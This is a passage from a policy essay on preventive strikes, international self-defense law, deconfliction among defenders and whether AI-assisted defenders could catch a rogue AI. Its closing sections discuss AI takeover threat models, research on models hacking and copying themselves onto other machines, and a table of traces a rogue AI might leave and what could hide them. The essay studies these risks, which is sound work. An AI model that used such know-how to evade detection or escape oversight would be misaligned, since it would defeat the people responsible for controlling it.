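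Defenses that cannot attack, such as bunkers and minefields, let a state protect itself without threatening its neighbor. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) summarizes Robert Jervis's influential argument that wars become more likely when attacking is cheap and effective. Betts objects that arms control favoring defensive forces has proved difficult or impossible in practice. Missile defenses can also cause fear, depending on what they protect. Interceptors around missile silos make it safer to wait, but a country whose cities were safe from missiles could strike first without fearing retaliation.

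### Which methods of active defense frighten a rival

A method of active defense raises a rival's fear if it increases what the rival would lose by waiting to attack. Threat hunting, decoys and spare equipment do not, because they only make an attack on the defender less rewarding. Hunt forward operations, which take place at the host country's invitation, are nearly as harmless. Arrests at home and seizures of criminals' servers also pose little threat to another government, unless it relies on those criminals.

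Intrusions into a rival's military networks are more dangerous because, as the cybersecurity dilemma implies, the rival cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack. They are most dangerous when they target what the rival would need to strike back, such as its missiles or the system that controls them. Plans to kill a country's leaders at the start of a war have a similar effect, since the leaders may attack while they still can. Sabotage of AI projects would cause the same fear if a rival thought its weapons would be sabotaged next.

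Experiments only partly support this reasoning. In Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's wargame, teams that knew their nuclear command system was vulnerable did not rush to use their weapons. But players risk nothing by waiting, so real leaders might be less patient.

### Why hunting a lone criminal is different

Police looking for a lone bomb maker don't have to worry about this spiral. He intends to attack no matter what they do, so they gain nothing by reassuring him. He also cannot disarm the police by striking first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that when one side is much stronger, both sides have less reason to preempt, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side has little to gain from moving first.

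The bomb maker, like the intruder at the waterworks, may still act early if he notices the police watching him. The police should therefore hide what they know and move quickly, whereas rival states are safer if they show each other that they are not preparing to attack and leave time to check. But a heavy-handed raid could convince someone who is still undecided that he has no other way out, so a threat assessment team may do better by talking to him.

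Some hunts for suspects create the same fear of being attacked first. An officer who meets an armed suspect in a dark hallway is like Schelling's householder facing an armed burglar, since each may shoot for fear that the other will shoot first. The officer is safer surrounding the building and waiting. If the suspect is hiding abroad, a raid can look like an attack on the country that shelters him. If he has a weapon that could kill millions, he is no longer weak, and threatening him might make him use it. Leaving him alone would be no safer, though, if he meant to use it anyway.

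## When international law allows a state to strike first

A state that strikes first usually claims self-defense. Anticipatory self-defense is the legal claim that a state may use force before it suffers an armed attack. Governments and lawyers have argued about its limits since a raid on an American steamboat in 1837.

### The Caroline

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island in the Niagara River, and the steamboat *Caroline* was carrying men and supplies to them from New York. On the night of December 29, a force from Canada crossed the river, set the boat on fire and let it drift toward Niagara Falls. At least one American died. Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod* recounts how the lieutenant governor of Upper Canada defended the raid as necessary self-defense.

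In April 1841 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that its raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lawyers call these two conditions necessity and proportionality.

Britain accepted the test in 1842 but said the raid had met it. *The Merits of the Case*, by the legal scholar Craig Forcese, cites a historian who thought it hardly had. According to Forcese's *Impasse*, British officials had evidence that the boat would bring more men the next day. But the evidence came from an American whom the raiders captured, so it could not have influenced the decision to attack.

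### Three readings of the UN Charter

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states from using force against one another. The Security Council can authorize exceptions, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers read those words in three ways.

On the strictest reading, a state may use force only once an attack has begun. Iran and many states of the Non-Aligned Movement take this position. Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations cites judgments of the International Court of Justice from 1986 and 2003 in its *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025). The 1986 judgment helps Iran less than the letter implies, because the court expressly declined to decide whether a state may respond to an imminent attack.

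The second reading also permits force against an imminent attack. Its supporters, who include the United States and Britain, argue that an "inherent" right must be older than the Charter, and that the *Caroline* test therefore still applies. Opponents reply that the words "if an armed attack occurs" would then have no purpose. In 2004 the UN High-level Panel, 16 experts appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan, endorsed the second reading, provided that nothing else would stop the attack and the response was proportionate.

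The third reading would allow force against a threat that is still forming. The 2002 US National Security Strategy argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction might give no visible warning, so the United States should act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack. The US government never adopted this as a legal theory, according to *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, a Just Security article by Brian Finucane, a lawyer who helped draft earlier American letters to the Security Council. It justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq instead by claiming that Iraq had broken a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

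The High-level Panel thought a state with good evidence of a distant threat should take it to the Security Council. If the Council refused to authorize force, there would still be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. But the last chance to prevent an attack may come soon, even when the attack itself is far off.

### Two meanings of "imminent"

An "imminent" attack can mean one that is close in time or one that the defender has one last chance to prevent, a distinction the international lawyer Marko Milanovic draws, according to Middle East Eye. Suppose a terrorist group has decided to bomb a city in two months, and its members will leave their camp tomorrow and scatter. A raid tonight would stop them, but by next week nobody will be able to find them. This attack is imminent only in the second sense, which requires an attacker who has both the intent and the capability to attack.

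*Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense* (Bethlehem, 2012) treats how soon an attack would come as only one factor in judging whether it is imminent. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, wrote the principles for attacks by nonstate groups. He would also consider how probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing series, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender will have another opportunity to stop it with less harm to bystanders.

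The rule for striking on uncertain evidence weighs the probability of an attack and the harm it would do, so it can justify striking almost anyone if the feared harm is large enough. The last-chance test avoids this only if it also requires proof that the enemy has decided to attack. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, uses a strict version of this condition, in which the enemy's leaders must have irrevocably committed themselves to attacking and no peaceful alternative may remain. Without the condition, a state could attack any rival that would soon be too strong to attack, which is preventive war.

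### Osirak

In June 1981 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the Charter. Iraq had not recently attacked Israel, so the strike was unlawful on the strict reading. It also failed both tests of imminence. Iraq had no bomb, and nobody had shown that it had decided to use one. Israel would have had later chances to prevent a nuclear attack, even if June 1981 was the last chance to destroy the reactor without releasing radioactive material.

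The United States voted for the resolution. Finucane quotes the American view that a state's capacity to destroy another is not enough reason to attack it. But the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the Council that her government considered the strike unlawful solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her explanation made it easier to justify a strike after negotiations had failed, as the United States later claimed they had with Iran.

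### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel used the last-chance argument for its June 2025 strikes on Iran. Danon and Sa'ar (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, called the strikes a last resort in the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They cited secret progress on a bomb, a plan to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years, and a recent statement by Iran's supreme leader that Israel must be "eradicated". The US government justified its own strikes as collective self-defense, which means helping another state defend itself (United States Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, 2025).

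Iran replied that it had attacked neither country and that its next round of talks with the United States was two days away when Israel struck. Völkerrechtsblog found no public evidence that Iran's leaders had decided on a nuclear attack or that the last chance to prevent one had come. Iranian leaders had been threatening to eradicate Israel for decades, so another such threat is weak evidence that an attack was near. Israel may have had better evidence that it kept secret, but other states could not check it.

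Some lawyers also defended the strikes as a response to earlier attacks. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, pointed to attacks by Iran and its allies that began in April 2024. This argument could satisfy even the strict reading, but Iran had last fired missiles at Israel in October 2024, eight months before the strikes. The Lieber Institute's *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* (2025) discusses the requirement that self-defense follow an attack without undue delay, which helps separate defense from revenge.

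Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Israel warned in its letter to the Security Council that effective defense would soon "no longer be possible" (quoted in Meletis, *The attack on Iran at the UN*, 2026). The United States argued that any judgment of whether an attack was imminent had to take account of decades of Iranian hostility (United States Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, 2026).

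In April the American argument changed. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) described the attack as the latest round of a war that had never ended, so the United States did not need to show again that force was necessary. It did not rely on imminence. The Israel Defense Forces' *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) also presented the attack as part of a war already under way.

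In a reply published by Just Security, *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, Finucane accuses the department of confusing the law on when a state may start using force with the law on how armies must behave during a conflict. The law on conduct can apply once one side captures a single soldier, but that capture would hardly justify a full-scale attack months later. Russia's existing conflict with Ukraine did not make its February 2022 invasion lawful. Trump had also declared the 2025 war over.

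This objection is convincing. If the department were right, two hostile states that had once exchanged fire could attack each other whenever they liked, as long as neither had clearly ended the conflict. A footnote in its memorandum goes further and places the last effective opportunity for self-defense before a "rogue" state obtains a nuclear weapon. This comes close to the third reading because it removes the need to prove that the state has decided to attack.

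In an open letter reproduced in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*, more than 100 international law experts called the 2026 attack a clear violation of the Charter. Many governments reacted more mildly. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggest that this gap may reflect a deeper crisis in the law. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* rejects their suggestion that the law must change.

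The Security Council did not condemn the American and Israeli attack on Iran, although it had condemned the Osirak raid. Its *Resolution 2817 (2026)* dealt with Iran's missile and drone attacks on neighboring states, and Iran's UN mission complained that the text left out the attack on Iran. The lack of condemnation is weak evidence that governments now accept preventive strikes, because the United States can veto any resolution against itself.

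### Attackers whom a state cannot or will not stop

Article 51 leaves open whether the attacker must be a state. After September 11, 2001, the Security Council recognized a right of self-defense against terrorism, and few governments objected when the United States attacked al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. The question is harder when a country did not send the attackers but has failed to stop them.

Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state may attack an armed group in another country without that country's consent if the country is unwilling or unable to stop the group's attacks. The United States relied on the doctrine in 2014 to bomb the Islamic State in Syria. Forcese traces the idea back to the time of the *Caroline*, quoting a complaint that American authorities were "either unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks on Canada. Bethlehem would require a reasonable and objective basis for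 believing that the host country is unwilling or unable to act, and no other effective way to stop an actual or imminent attack.

Supporters argue that without the doctrine, attackers would be safe as soon as they crossed a border. Opponents, including Mexico and Brazil, object that it weakens the Charter's limits on force. The state that wants to strike decides whether the host state has tried hard enough to stop the attackers, even though the host may have done nothing wrong. In practice, only militarily strong states can use the doctrine, and they use it mostly against weak ones.

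### When a cyber operation counts as force

No treaty defines when a cyber operation counts as a use of force. The most influential guide is the nonbinding *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which an international group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia. Under its test, a cyber operation counts if its scale and effects are comparable to those of physical force. Opening a dam's gates by computer and drowning a village would count, just as bombing the dam would, but stealing the dam's blueprints would not.

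Force must also be serious enough to count as an "armed attack" before the victim may respond with force under Article 51. The United States rejects this distinction between force and armed attack, but the International Court of Justice and most states accept it. The first edition of the Tallinn Manual treats Stuxnet, which broke Iranian centrifuges, as a use of force, but its experts disagreed on whether it was an armed attack. France and the Netherlands do not rule out treating an operation that causes no physical damage as force, for example if it crippled an economy.

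### What states may do below that level

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act that becomes lawful because it responds to another state's breach of international law. If one government's hackers wipe a second government's tax records, the second may break into and disable the servers the hackers use. The response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the other state obey the law. The victim must usually ask that state to stop first.

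The victim also bears the risk of blaming the wrong state. If South Korea had disabled North Korean servers in response to Olympic Destroyer, it would have broken the law, however convincing the false clues pointing to North Korea were. Countermeasures against independent criminals are harder to justify, because a state must have broken the law first. France and Germany think a state does so if it knowingly lets its territory be used for serious cyberattacks on others. Britain and Israel doubt that such a duty yet binds states in cyberspace.

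A state can plead necessity even if no other state has done anything wrong. It may break a rule if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and if doing so does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain enough. The dispute over timing therefore also arises with necessity, but most lawyers agree that necessity cannot justify armed force.

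A state needs these excuses only if entering a foreign network is otherwise illegal. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that no specific rule prohibits violating sovereignty in cyberspace. On that view, an intrusion is lawful unless it breaks another rule, such as the ban on coercing another state. The Tallinn experts thought a rule against violating sovereignty did exist and that an operation would break it by damaging equipment or interfering with government functions, but they could not agree on intrusions with lesser effects. The African Union declared in 2024 that any unauthorized access by a state to computers in another country is unlawful.

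Cyber Command's deletion of Islamic State propaganda from a German server could therefore be lawful on the British view and unlawful on the African one.

### A dangerous program on foreign servers

Suppose a program that nobody controls is running on servers in one country and has begun breaking into another country's waterworks, where it could poison the water. The host government knows about it and refuses to act. The victim's options become harder to justify as they become more forceful:

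| Action | What would make it lawful |
|---|---|
| Block the program's traffic at home, or restrict trade with the host | No special justification, unless a treaty forbids it |
| Enter the servers to study the program | The British view of sovereignty, or one of the two grounds below |
| Disable the program as a countermeasure | A binding duty on the host to stop it, and usually a prior request |
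| Disable it out of necessity | Grave and imminent peril, no other way, and no serious harm to the host's essential interests |
| Bomb the data center | Security Council approval, or an actual or imminent armed attack that nothing milder would stop |

Necessity is probably the best ground for disabling the program, because the victim does not have to prove who made it or that the host broke a rule. The victim must still know what else the servers are used for, because if they also run the host's hospitals, shutting them down could harm an essential interest of that country.

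Bombing is much harder to justify. The law of self-defense assumes an attacker, and if nobody controls the program, the victim cannot prove that any leader decided to attack. The victim could argue that mass poisoning should count as an armed attack whatever caused it, but no court has settled this. Even if it won that argument, it would still have to show that the data center was a lawful military target, a question raised in Just Security after Iran attacked Amazon data centers in 2026.

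If the program has copied itself to ten countries, the victim needs consent or a legal justification in each of them.

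## Coordinating many independent defenders

A dangerous program with copies in ten countries might have ten police forces looking for it, along with intelligence agencies, security companies and the owners of the servers. Having more searchers makes it more likely that someone will find the program. But searchers can also ruin one another's work, so they need deconfliction, which means checking planned operations against each other.

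### How defenders get in each other's way

Defenders sometimes attack one another's people or tools. A detective who arranges to buy drugs may be dealing with an undercover officer from another force, and each may draw a gun on the other. Defenders can also destroy a source that somebody else is watching, or alert the target too early.

In August 2006, British police were watching a group in London that planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. When Pakistan arrested Rashid Rauf, the group's link to al-Qaeda, the police had to arrest the plotters that night, before news of his arrest could reach them. The police had wanted more time to gather evidence, and the first jury convicted nobody of plotting against aircraft.

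The best-known case of a destroyed intelligence source is an online forum for jihadists that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up as a honeypot, to identify extremists and uncover plots against Saudi Arabia. By 2008 the US military believed that fighters were also using the forum to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq. When officials from several agencies debated what to do, the CIA objected to losing the intelligence, but the military prevailed and attacked the servers that hosted the forum.

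The US Department of Defense's covert attack on an extremist forum apparently disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, according to *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute* (Brecher, 2012). The Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated* points out that the Americans could have asked the Saudis to switch the forum off. Closing it may also have achieved little. Gizmodo's *The Department of Defense Covertly Dismantled a Terrorist Message Board* reports that the CIA believed the extremists moved to places that were harder to monitor, and that a researcher estimated a shutdown stops such activity for a day or two at most.

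Jihadica's *Spy Forums* said the forum was probably al-Hesbah and blamed poor coordination between agencies. A reader replied that the agencies had all known what the others were doing but disagreed. The reports of a long debate support the reader. Deconfliction can reveal that two operations conflict, but someone still has to decide which one goes ahead.

A similar dispute arose in 2010 over *Inspire*, a new al-Qaeda magazine in English. emptywheel's *Anglo-Americans at Cyberwar* quotes a press report that the head of Cyber Command wanted to block the magazine and that the CIA objected that this would expose its sources. The CIA won, but British officials went ahead with an operation they had been preparing themselves. Most of the first issue came out as garbled code, made from cupcake recipes. The American decision to hold back made little difference because an ally could act alone.

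### How police avoid collisions

American police forces register planned raids, undercover purchases and surveillance in shared databases. One of these is RISSafe, run by RISS, a network of regional information-sharing centers. An officer enters the time and place of an operation directly or asks a watch center to enter them. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, if details such as the time, date or location of two operations match, the agencies involved receive an immediate warning. Their investigators can then call each other and resolve the conflict before either operation begins.

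An undated U.S. Department of Justice summary reports more than 300,000 registered operations and more than 100,000 conflicts. In one Minnesota case, two task forces had planned drug purchases in the same apartment building. A conflict is only a match between two entries, so the figures do not measure how many operations would have ended badly.

The database can warn only about operations that officers enter. The United States also has three such systems, so two squads could register the same address in different systems. *Support for Event Deconfliction Systems in Support of Officer Safety and Wellness*, a resolution by the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), mentions efforts to connect the systems.

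A register of cyber operations could match server addresses instead of street addresses. Intelligence agencies would hesitate to list the servers they watch, but cryptographic methods can compare two lists and reveal only the entries on both. A harder problem is that two agencies may be pursuing the same hackers through different servers, which would produce no match.

### Why one mistaken defender is enough

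Suppose 20 defenders examine the same harmless server, and 19 correctly leave it alone. The server still goes offline if the twentieth attacks it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each of several well-meaning people can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone. For example, many people could have brought rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who brought one or two dozen in 1859. Rabbits became one of the country's worst pests.

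If each of *n* defenders has a probability *p* of misjudging a harmless target, independently of the others, the chance that at least one attacks it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20 independent defenders each have a 2 percent chance of acting in error, the chance that at least one does is 33 percent. Requiring two defenders to agree reduces it to 6 percent, but they will miss more real threats. The table assumes that each defender has a 20 percent chance of recognizing a real threat.

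| Defenders who must agree | Chance of attacking a harmless target | Chance of acting against a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 99% |
| 2 | 6% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 79% |

Agreement also takes time. Suppose each defender alone would need 40 days on average to recognize a threat, with the same chance of recognizing it each day. With 20 defenders, the first will recognize it after two days on average, and the second after about four. If the attack is three days away, the second defender's confirmation will usually come too late.

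Requiring defenders to agree before they attack works as a safeguard only if their mistakes are unrelated. If there is a 1 percent chance that the same forged clue fools all of them, the risk of a mistaken attack is at least 1 percent, however many have to agree. The fake header in Olympic Destroyer could have misled any number of analysts who relied on it.

Defenders who can't communicate can still reduce the risk by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Someone who sees a good case for an attack should ask why nobody else has attacked. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger the evidence should be in a simple model, where the true value of acting and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated value is above zero. If two people could act, each should do so only when their estimate is above 0.54,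 or above 1 if there are four.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without society's consent have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favor their advice. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues presumably thought he shouldn't. But they say people may remember the successes better.

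A lone defender may be the only one to notice a real threat, so always requiring agreement before acting would be dangerous. It makes more sense to ask for agreement only before steps that are hard to undo, such as wiping a server, and to seek it from someone with different evidence.

### Clearing American cyber operations

The curse also works in reverse when any agency can block an operation. Suppose ten agencies review a worthwhile operation and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting. If a single objection stops it, they will block the operation about 40 percent of the time. American rules for cyber operations have at times let too many agencies veto an operation and at other times required too few checks.

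In 2008 a malicious program called Agent.btz got into US military networks. The military's cyber unit proposed disabling it on other computers, including some abroad. Senior officials refused because the program seemed to be spying rather than attacking, according to a press report quoted by Lawfare. In 2012 President Obama set up a formal review process with Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20). Agencies with an interest in an operation could raise objections, and the president had to approve operations likely to have serious consequences.

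This review slowed Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command's 2016 attack on the Islamic State's online media. The Defense Post cites an earlier report that objections from the FBI and the CIA delayed the operation. In documents released later, CyberScoop found a complaint that vetting targets was "lengthy and difficult".

Cyber Command's own procedures were also poor. In a briefing, U.S. Cyber Command (2016) called its operational deconfliction process "too immature to execute" and asked whether an ally who received a target from the Americans would check it against American operations. During the mission, participants still had version 13 of a checklist after the operations center had moved to version 14. According to HSToday, the adversary came close to discovering the operation at least once.

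President Trump replaced PPD-20 in 2018 with rules that required less review by other agencies. His August 2026 memorandum on private companies restored a broader review, but only for the companies' operations. Officials must compare each plan with the work of federal law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, the Treasury, Defense and Justice. Cooper and Chertoff think this may reflect a need to move more slowly as companies become involved. They also expect the agencies' overlapping interests to make the procedures hard to write.

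Agencies can save time by settling some questions before an opportunity arises. *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (Chesney, 2012) describes an order from 2003 or 2004 that set out who had to approve operations against al-Qaeda in each country. Before the order, approval could take days when special operations forces had only hours to act. Under it, they could kill al-Qaeda members in Iraq and Afghanistan without higher approval. They needed the defense secretary's approval in Somalia and the president's in Pakistan or Syria.

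Chesney doubts that such a list would work as well for computer networks, because one operation can affect servers in several countries. The same code may also both spy and do damage, so it is hard to say beforehand which rules apply. Exchanging staff may be easier. The special operations forces brought as many as 100 CIA officers into their headquarters in Iraq and sent about 75 of their own people to agencies in Washington.

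### Why companies keep attacks to themselves

Defenders can also help each other by sharing what they find. If the waterworks tells other utilities which address its intruder used, they can search their own logs for it. But a company that reports an attack may reveal a security failure to its customers and regulators, and it may face lawsuits. Competitors who exchange information also risk breaking antitrust law.

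The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. According to the law firm Hunton, companies that follow the act's rules get some protection from lawsuits and from regulators' use of what they share, and they do not lose legal privilege by sharing it. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) also lists protection under antitrust law. Sharing remains voluntary, and many companies do it through information sharing and analysis centers, industry groups that collect members' reports and can pass them on without naming the victim.

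Legal protection has not guaranteed steady sharing. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated exchange for indicators, such as malicious addresses and file hashes. The department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared there fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important federal contributor stopped sharing.

Sources of threat data also differ greatly in what they contain. Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two commercial services in 2020 and found that, even for 22 hacking groups both covered, no more than about 4 percent of the indicators on average appeared in both. Each service therefore probably misses most of what there is to find, and a company gains a lot by combining sources.

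Companies react when they lose legal protection. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished a council that had let companies and officials discuss threats in private. The oil and gas industry then stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). The department announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. Industries chose their own representatives on the old council, but the head of CISA has the final say over the new one's members. This may let CISA call meetings faster, but companies may be less willing to talk to people they did not choose.

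The future of the 2015 law is uncertain. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It lapsed again for four days early in 2026, and the current extension runs only until December 11, 2026.

Business groups want Congress to add a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law to the annual defense bill, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

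The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that without the law, the government might again not know the extent of the threats it faces. Sharing between companies could also collapse, although the automated exchange might survive because the department was already building it under other powers. The lapses so far were probably too short to test these predictions. Another lapse would also affect the August 2026 hacking program, since Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum does not itself protect businesses that give the hackers threat information.

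### Sharing mistakes, and sharing between AI agents

Sharing can spread errors as well as warnings. If 20 defenders automatically block every address that any of them reports, the 33 percent chance that at least one misjudges a harmless server becomes a 33 percent chance that all of them block it. An attacker who joined the exchange could get a hospital's server blocked by reporting it. Defenders should share their evidence along with their conclusions, and record where it came from. Otherwise 20 copies of one report can be mistaken for 20 independent confirmations, an error that also affected prewar intelligence on Iraq.

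AI agents could exchange and check such evidence much faster than people, but there is little public evidence on how well this works between separate organizations. The agents in the COHORT experiment all worked for the same defender. A test of independent defenders would need agents with different models and private data, and some of the agents would have to submit false reports. Researchers would have to count both the intruders the agents caught and the harmless machines they blocked.

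## Whether many AI-assisted defenders could hunt down a rogue

A police force could start 10,000 copies of an AI program overnight, much faster than it could hire that many detectives. Some AI researchers therefore expect defenders to stay ahead of any rogue, human or AI.

### The case for good AI against bad AI

In March 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that people could use well-behaved AIs against one that went rogue. He described this as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He expected AI to improve gradually and in many places at once, with each advance spreading quickly, so no system would get far ahead of the rest. If a hostile government used AI to spread propaganda, for example, its messages would first have to get past citizens' own AI assistants, which would discard them like spam.

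Spam is an easy case, because one message that gets through does little harm. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues more generally that humanity could survive even a superintelligence with harmful goals, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. For example, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is a poor and isolated country.

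Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and compares how much attackers and defenders have. Police forces and armies now have far more resources than criminals and terrorists, which keeps order. AI would make both sides more effective, but order should survive as long as the defenders keep their lead. He concedes that AI may not help both sides equally. If defenders start with 100 times the attackers' resources, and AI makes attackers 50 times as effective but defenders only five times, the defenders' lead shrinks from 100 times to ten times.

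He gives two reasons to expect that attackers would not gain so much. First, killing 1,000 people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones, so the difficulty of an attack rises faster than its size. Second, better intelligence before Pearl Harbor and September 11 would have helped the defenders more than the attackers. The first reason does not hold for a contagious disease, which could kill millions after a single release.

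The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* explains why this hope is attractive. If defenders could stop a superintelligence at the moment it tried to do harm, they would also be safe from people who used an obedient one maliciously. Even openly released models would then no longer threaten human survival.

### Bostrom's preventive policing

Bostrom's vulnerable-world hypothesis is the main argument against relying on the defenders' greater resources. If a technology makes mass killing easy and nothing can stop an attack once it starts, a hundredfold lead in resources does not help, because the defenders have to catch everyone who would use the technology before they attack.

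Bostrom describes the surveillance that hunting down a rogue might take. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would screen the recordings, and officers would review anything suspicious and intervene within minutes. He presents this as an extreme case and acknowledges that the same system could keep a tyrant in power permanently.

The surveillance system would also make many mistakes. If it caught nearly all of the roughly 8,000 would-be destroyers in Bostrom's estimate and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else, it would flag eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real threat. It might be tolerable for an officer to watch a minute of each flagged person's recording, but not to arrest all those people. Even a system that made no mistakes would record every meeting between a journalist and a source.

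Barak rejects the hypothesis. He expects the defenders' AI to discover any dangerous technology first, which would give them time to prepare. He also notes how quickly governments imposed harsh restrictions in the COVID-19 pandemic. But early discovery helps only if a defense exists, and governments imposed most of those restrictions after the virus had reached their countries.

He does agree with Bostrom that catching people matters more than refusing to help them, and quotes a colleague's remark that an alarm protects a house better than a lock. Someone who wants an AI model's help with a weapon can keep asking until it answers, but each question risks alerting the company. If that risk is 5 percent per question, 50 questions have a 92 percent chance of alerting the company at least once. But an honest biologist may ask just as many, so the alarm must depend on questions that honest biologists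 rarely ask.

Monitoring an AI company's customers is much less intrusive than recording everyone's life. Barak still worries that AI will make it easier for governments to watch and control people. To protect privacy, Barak suggests running some models on people's own devices, but no company can monitor how those models are used.

### The defenders' handicaps

Legal limits may slow defenders even when they have more computing power than the rogue. A rogue can use any computer it manages to enter, while the analyst at the waterworks needed nine days to get help with one dental clinic's server. Defenders could agree on permissions in advance, but that gets harder with every country involved.

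Many defenders also have no common authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes AI agents that one organization governs from agents that meet on the open internet, where their interactions can cause failures that no single organization can prevent. For instance, two hunting programs from different countries might each mistake the other for the rogue.

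Defenders would need the same break-in skills as the rogue in order to search computers whose owners have not let them in. A program with those skills is dangerous if someone steals it. If 100 organizations each had a copy, and each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 63 percent. Giving the program to only five organizations would cut this to about 5 percent, but then there would no longer be many defenders.

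The defenders may also fail together. Copies of one model share its blind spots, and a trick that makes one copy stand down will probably work on all of them. Suppose any model has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that the rogue can exploit. If 1,000 defenders all use the same model, the chance of losing all of them is 5 percent. If they are divided equally among four models with unrelated flaws, that chance falls to less than one in 100,000. However, the chance of losing at least a quarter rises from 5 to 19 percent, so using several models helps only if the remaining defenders can manage without the others and can handle any that the rogue has turned against them.

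### Hunting a rogue person

A person is in some ways the easier target. He can't copy himself, so one arrest may be enough to stop him. He also needs materials and a place to work, and he often tells someone what he is planning.

AI can help defenders put scattered information together. In the Southport case, several agencies each held part of the attacker's history, and a program with access to all their files could have assembled it in seconds. The agencies would have had to grant that access, and a system that joins everyone's school, health and police records is a step toward the surveillance that Bostrom describes.

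AI also changes the evidence an attacker leaves. Someone who once needed a chemist and a programmer might now ask a model, which removes two people who could have informed on him. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can report him instead, but it can't if he downloaded the model and runs it himself.

Defenders then have to rely on what he does in the physical world. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check each order against the genes of known pathogens. If he has to get past four such checks, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of catching him, he gets past all four only about 6 percent of the time. But a scientist who already works with pathogens may have a legitimate reason for every order, and adding more AI searchers does not make it easier to tell a legitimate order from a malicious one.

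### What a rogue AI needs and what traces it leaves

A rogue AI has to run on computers with suitable chips. It needs a way to pay for or steal their use, and a network connection to act on the world. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests on deliberately vulnerable computers, some AI models could break into another machine and set up a working copy of themselves there.

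In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether outsiders could use mostly public information to detect an AI that had slipped out of control. They interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 kinds of trace. The table combines some of these traces with the rogue's needs.

| What the AI needs | Possible traces | Who is best placed to see them | What can hide them |
|---|---|---|---|
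| Computing | Unexplained use of chips, unusual orders for server time | Cloud companies and server owners | The growing number of legitimate AI agents |
| Money | Odd bills and payments | Banks and cloud companies | Payment from a stolen account, until its owner sees the bill |
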